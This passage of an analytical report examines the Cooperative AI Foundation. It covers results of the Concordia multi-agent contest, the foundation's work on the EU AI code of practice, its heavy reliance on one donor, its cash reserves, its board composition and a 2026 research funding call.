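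Entrants wrote the code that surrounds a language model, such as its memory and instructions. All had to use the same small model, Gemma 2, so that entrants with more money could not use a better one. In some tests, copies of the entry made up most of the group, while in others the entry was in the minority and had to adapt to unfamiliar agents' habits. As in the Melting Pot contest, the organisers held back the final scenarios.

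The contest attracted 197 participants and 878 submissions. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest*, 25 teams entered the final evaluation and 15 of their agents beat the best ready-made one. Smith and colleagues found that only five agents did significantly better than a ready-made "rational agent", while most did about as well or worse. Both counts may be right, because CAIF's 15 could include agents that won by margins too small to rule out chance.

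The average score was 0.426, where 1 is the theoretical maximum. Before the contest began, the organisers labelled each scenario with the skills they thought it required, so they could not fit the labels to the results. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour.

Several entrants reported that their agents had done much better on the practice scenarios than in the final, which suggests that the entrants had tuned their agents too closely to the practice set. Gemma 2 also sometimes produced irrelevant text. The low scores therefore reflect the limits of one small model from 2024 as well as the difficulty of cooperation, and they are little evidence of how the far more capable models in use now would perform. However, CAIF's main aim was to build a community of researchers,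 and the turnout is encouraging for that aim.

### The European code of practice

CAIF's main policy work in 2024 was on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how companies can comply with parts of the EU's AI Act. CAIF presented a short version of its draft report on multi-agent risks and joined the working groups on classifying risks and on reducing them. It says later drafts of the code included most of the passages on multi-agent risks that it proposed for the list of risks.

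The final code came out on 10 July 2025. It is voluntary, but companies that decline to follow it may face closer scrutiny, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The European Commission says that, under the code, providers of the riskiest models must consider how autonomously a model can act and how people use it in agents. These requirements are close to CAIF's concerns, but many others shared those concerns. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part in the drafting, according to Hill (2025), in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. CAIF's account of its influence on the drafts is specific enough to be plausible, but the final text might have covered agents without CAIF's input.

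### What CAIF could measure

CAIF counted nine of its eleven listed activities for 2024 as complete. Completion is weak evidence of results, since one of the nine was the launch of the new grant process. The report on multi-agent risks was not ready until February 2025, and the search for new trustees was still under way.

CAIF held a summer school with 46 participants and a retreat for senior researchers with 38, both in Santa Cruz, California. Most of those who answered a survey after the retreat said it had led to new projects or collaborations. After the summer school, 74% reported more motivation to pursue a career in cooperative AI. However, students who apply for such a school are likely to be keen already, and their enthusiasm after four days together may not last.

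CAIF published its first impact report in March 2025, covering its work up to the end of 2024. Tilli (2025), in *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report*, describes it as mainly an account of CAIF's activities and the reasons for expecting them to do good. Tilli thought it too early to judge the long-term impact of the research projects, many of which were still running. That is reasonable for the three 2024 grants, which run until 2026 or 2027. The summer schools are easier to assess, since CAIF could count how many of the 2023 and 2024 students went on to work in the field.

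## Reliance on one donor: the rest of the pledge, board seats and later funders

By the end of 2024 CAIF had recorded about £7.1 million in donations (calculated), nearly all apparently from Macroscopic Ventures. CAIF's plans for 2025 and beyond depended on how much more the funder would pay. That amount is hard to work out because the four-year commitment in CAIF's accounts is $3.6 million smaller than the $15 million pledge.

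### How much was left after 2024

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) put the commitment at £8.95 million in its 2023 accounts and at $11.4 million a year later. These are the same amount at $1.273 to the pound, roughly the rate at the end of 2023 (calculated). CAIF does not say when the four years began, and the amount still to come depends on that.

| | Four years from 2022 | Four years from 2023 |
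|---|---|---|
| Commitment | £8.95m | £8.95m |
| Recorded July–December 2022 | £2.42m | not included |
| Recorded 2023 | £1.95m | £1.95m |
| Recorded 2024 | £2.36m | £2.36m |
| Left after 2024 (calculated) | £2.2m, for 2025 | £4.6m, for 2025 and 2026 |

The size of the instalments does not help to choose between the two, because either way the remaining payments would average between £2.2 million and £2.3 million a year, much like the earlier ones. The missing $3.6 million is better evidence.

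The Cooperative AI Foundation recorded donations of £413,991 in the year to June 2022 and £2,423,939 in the following six months, which total $3.5 million (calculated at about $1.35 and $1.21 to the pound respectively). If the four years began in 2023, this $3.5 million and the $11.4 million for 2023 to 2026 would account for all but about $100,000 of the pledge.

If the four years began in 2022, only the £413,991 (about $560,000) falls outside them. That leaves $3 million unexplained, the same amount the funder promised directly to the game theory lab at Carnegie Mellon University. The funder may have counted that money towards the $15 million, although the EA Forum's older entry lists the two separately.

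A 2023 start is more likely, because it explains the difference using only money that CAIF recorded. In that case, roughly $6 million would still have been due after 2024, and the funder would complete its pledge in 2026. This inference relies on approximate exchange rates, and CAIF's 2022 figures do not name the donor.

Neither CAIF nor the funder appears to have explained the difference publicly. In May 2026 CAIF still cited the full $15 million on its website. Its 2025 accounts may settle the question. They were due by the end of October 2026, and in May CAIF's OpenCharities entry still ended with 2024.

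The later instalments may also have been less certain than the word "commitment" suggests. Under accrual accounting, CAIF would normally have recorded an unconditional promise of £8.95 million as income all at once. It recorded one instalment a year instead, so the funder had probably tied each payment to a particular year or kept some right to withhold it (inferred).

### Large reserves, held in cash

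CAIF could have survived a missed payment because it had reserves of £2,084,607 at the end of 2023 and £2,720,897 at the end of 2024. The 2024 reserves would have covered about nineteen months of spending at that year's rate, or more than three and a half years if it made no new grants (calculated).

CAIF's own policy sets a much lower target of at least three months' general operating costs, which CAIF put at £25,000 in 2023 and £150,000 in 2024. The 2023 figure was too low. Excluding grants, events and currency losses, CAIF spent about £310,000 that year, or around £77,000 every three months (calculated). The 2024 figure is more realistic, but still small for a charity that would lose almost all its income if one donor left. The trustees described the reserves as "way in excess" of the policy in both years, but given this dependence, reserves of that size were arguably more sensible than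 the policy's target.

CAIF's handling of the money is harder to defend. It held its reserves in cash and did not use interest-bearing accounts. Its bank balance was £3.61 million at the start of 2024 and £3.96 million at the end, and central bank rates in both Britain and the United States stayed above 4% all year. Interest of 4% on the average of those two balances would have been about £150,000 (calculated), roughly the size of CAIF's 2023 grant to the University of Bonn. The real figure would depend on when the instalment arrived and which accounts CAIF could open. Even half as much would have paid for several PhD students' conference travel and computing, and earning it would have carried little risk.

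### The funder's seat on the board

Ruairi Donnelly, who co-founded the funder, was a CAIF trustee from the beginning until 6 June 2025. Jesse Clifton, a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic Ventures, joined the board that day, so the funder has always had someone on the board. CAIF does not describe the seat as reserved for the funder.

A sole donor's representative may have more influence than one vote out of five suggests, because the other trustees know who will pay next year's bills. The arrangement also has advantages. The donor can see how CAIF spends its money without demanding special reports, and Clifton knows the subject. CAIF and its partners cite his work from 2020 among the research behind their 2026 call for proposals.

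The trustees set CAIF's strategy, appoint its executives and decide on its larger grants. These were grants above £200,000 in the 2023 accounts and above £50,000 in the 2024 accounts, while the limit for other spending stayed at £200,000. The change is substantial because CAIF makes few grants above £200,000. The executives could have approved Harvard's £169,401 grant in 2024 by themselves under the old limit, but all three of that year's research grants would go to the board under the new one. The executives would still decide on individual PhD fellowships, which cost about £35,000 each.

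The lower limit gives the funder's representative a vote on more of CAIF's research projects. CAIF does not give its reason for the lower limit, which may instead have been meant as a check on staff. In 2025, CAIF's staff replaced outside researchers in recommending grants, and they now both find projects and recommend them.

The rest of the board also changed in 2025. In May, Gillian Hadfield replaced Allan Dafoe as chair, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, became a trustee. Thore Graepel of Google DeepMind joined in October. In May 2026, the OpenCharities entry listed five trustees: Hadfield, Dafoe, Tang, Graepel and Clifton. CAIF's website also listed Eric Horvitz. Both lists included two researchers from Google DeepMind and one from the funder.

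As a CAIF trustee until 1 March 2025, Dario Amodei helped oversee a gift from a donor that had invested in Anthropic, the company he runs. The EA Forum's entry on Macroscopic Ventures has no information on whether the funder still holds its stake.

There is little sign in CAIF's record that it favours Anthropic, though that is the obvious worry. CAIF listed no grants to the company in 2023 or 2024. Its proposals for the European code of practice would, if anything, have given companies like Anthropic more to do.

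### What counts as a related-party transaction

CAIF reported no related-party transactions in either year. It follows the Charities SORP, the statement of recommended practice for British charity accounts, which is based on the accounting standard FRS 102. Under these rules, a related-party transaction is a transfer of resources, services or obligations between a charity and a person or organisation closely connected to it, whether or not anyone charges a price, so a donation can count as one.

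Related parties include a charity's trustees, their close relatives and the organisations they control. Sharing a director or trustee does not by itself make two organisations related, so Donnelly's roles at both CAIF and Polaris were not enough to make Polaris's donations related-party transactions. They would have been if Donnelly had controlled Polaris, alone or jointly, or if Polaris had controlled CAIF. CAIF presumably judged that neither was true, and one seat out of five is well short of control. Its auditors, Griffin, checked whether its related-party disclosures were complete and approved the 2024 accounts without reservations.

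Advisers are not trustees, so grants to their universities don't have to appear in the related-party note, though an outsider might want to know about them. CAIF's website lists seven researchers as advisers. Vincent Conitzer and Natasha Jaques have led projects that CAIF funded, and Jakob Foerster's laboratory at Oxford was due to host another. Some of these grants predate the advisers' official roles, which CAIF planned to introduce only from 2024. The Charity Commission lists two CAIF policies on conflicts of interest but does not publish what they require.

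### The case for a single long-term donor, and against it

The best argument for long-term core funding is that research is slow. Tilli writes that work like CAIF's typically takes years to produce measurable benefits. Some universities also cannot advertise a research post until they have secured the money for several years of it. CAIF's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* reprints questions and answers for the 2026 call that cover this problem. Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropic organisation that manages the call, usually pays for long projects one year at a time, but offers to pay more in advance where a university needs it.

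CAIF's record supports this argument. It could promise universities £1.80 million in 2023, much of it payable in later years, because it had money in the bank and expected more. According to the Charity Commission, it spent nothing on fundraising from 2022 to 2024. When it found few good proposals in 2024, it could wait for better ones, whereas a charity whose grant is about to expire has a reason to fund whatever is available.

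The donor also paid during what was probably its worst period. In 2023 it paid CAIF the £2.26 million owed at the end of 2022, along with a new instalment, despite the fall in its estimated wealth and the collapse of FTX.

Schmidt Sciences argues for shorter commitments. It says yearly payments let it respond to changing circumstances and improve project management, because each payment depends on the progress researchers report. This is a serious criticism when applied to CAIF, which in 2024 received a larger instalment, made fewer research grants and added to its already large reserves. Polaris may have looked closely at CAIF's work and been satisfied with it, but CAIF had no other major donor who might have disagreed.

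Having several donors also protects a charity if one of them leaves. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that the AI safety nonprofit secured that sum in 2025 from supporters including Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. CAIF works in a narrower field and might have struggled to attract as many. Its plans for 2024 and its strategy both included getting other funders interested in cooperative AI. Yet its income from everyone but its main donor was at most £8,165 in 2024, less than half the £22,317 of the year before.

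On this evidence, the donor was reliable, and CAIF's reserves gave it time to find another if necessary. The greater drawback was that CAIF faced little outside pressure to spend its money well, or even to earn interest on it.

### New partners in 2026

CAIF is now a small part of its donor's work. The average instalment of the four-year commitment, $2.85 million, is less than a tenth of the donor's roughly $30 million in grants in 2025 (calculated). The donor could therefore easily afford to keep supporting CAIF, although CAIF has to compete with the donor's newer interests, such as the welfare of AI systems. CAIF has also become more expensive to run. Its website listed eleven staff in May 2026, compared with an average of six employees in 2024.

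On 11 June 2026 CAIF announced a call for research proposals worth up to $10 million (Cooperative AI Foundation, *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*). ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is a British public body that funds research. Google's charitable arm, Google.org, also supports the call. Researchers could apply for up to $300,000, or for between $300,000 and $1 million, for projects lasting one to two years. By comparison, the largest award on CAIF's list for 2023 and 2024 was $500,000, to Stanford.

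The partners have not published how much each is contributing. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) gives the same total without a breakdown. According to the rules, a "specific party or parties" will fund each successful project, so the $10 million may be several separate budgets added together instead of a shared fund. CAIF might be contributing money, expertise or both. Any money from CAIF would probably have come originally from Macroscopic Ventures (inferred), which is not a named partner. CAIF could hardly be paying for most of the call, since its reserves at the end of 2024 were only about $3.4 million (calculated at $1.25 to the pound).

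The new partners' interests also differ from those behind CAIF's earlier grants. Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* calls for technical work on large numbers of AI agents that belong to different owners. It excludes AI that helps people negotiate with one another, which was the purpose of CAIF's 2024 grant to Harvard. It also excludes simple games unless researchers have a credible way to extend the results to realistic AI agents, so the Bonn project on public good games might not have qualified either. CAIF could fund such work because its donor let it choose what to fund. However, a precise list of topics may keep CAIF from receiving as many unsuitable applications as it did in 2024.

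Applications closed on 8 August, and the partners expected to announce the awards in autumn 2026. No list of recipients appears to have come out by early December.

CAIF has reduced its support for new PhD students. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* no longer covers tuition or living costs. It offers $7,000 a year for conferences and computing, $600 for wellbeing and productivity, and small equipment grants. Fellowships last one year, and any extension depends partly on "CAIF's funding allocation". CAIF may want to spread its money over more students, but one would also expect this change from a charity whose four-year funding commitment runs out at the end of 2026.
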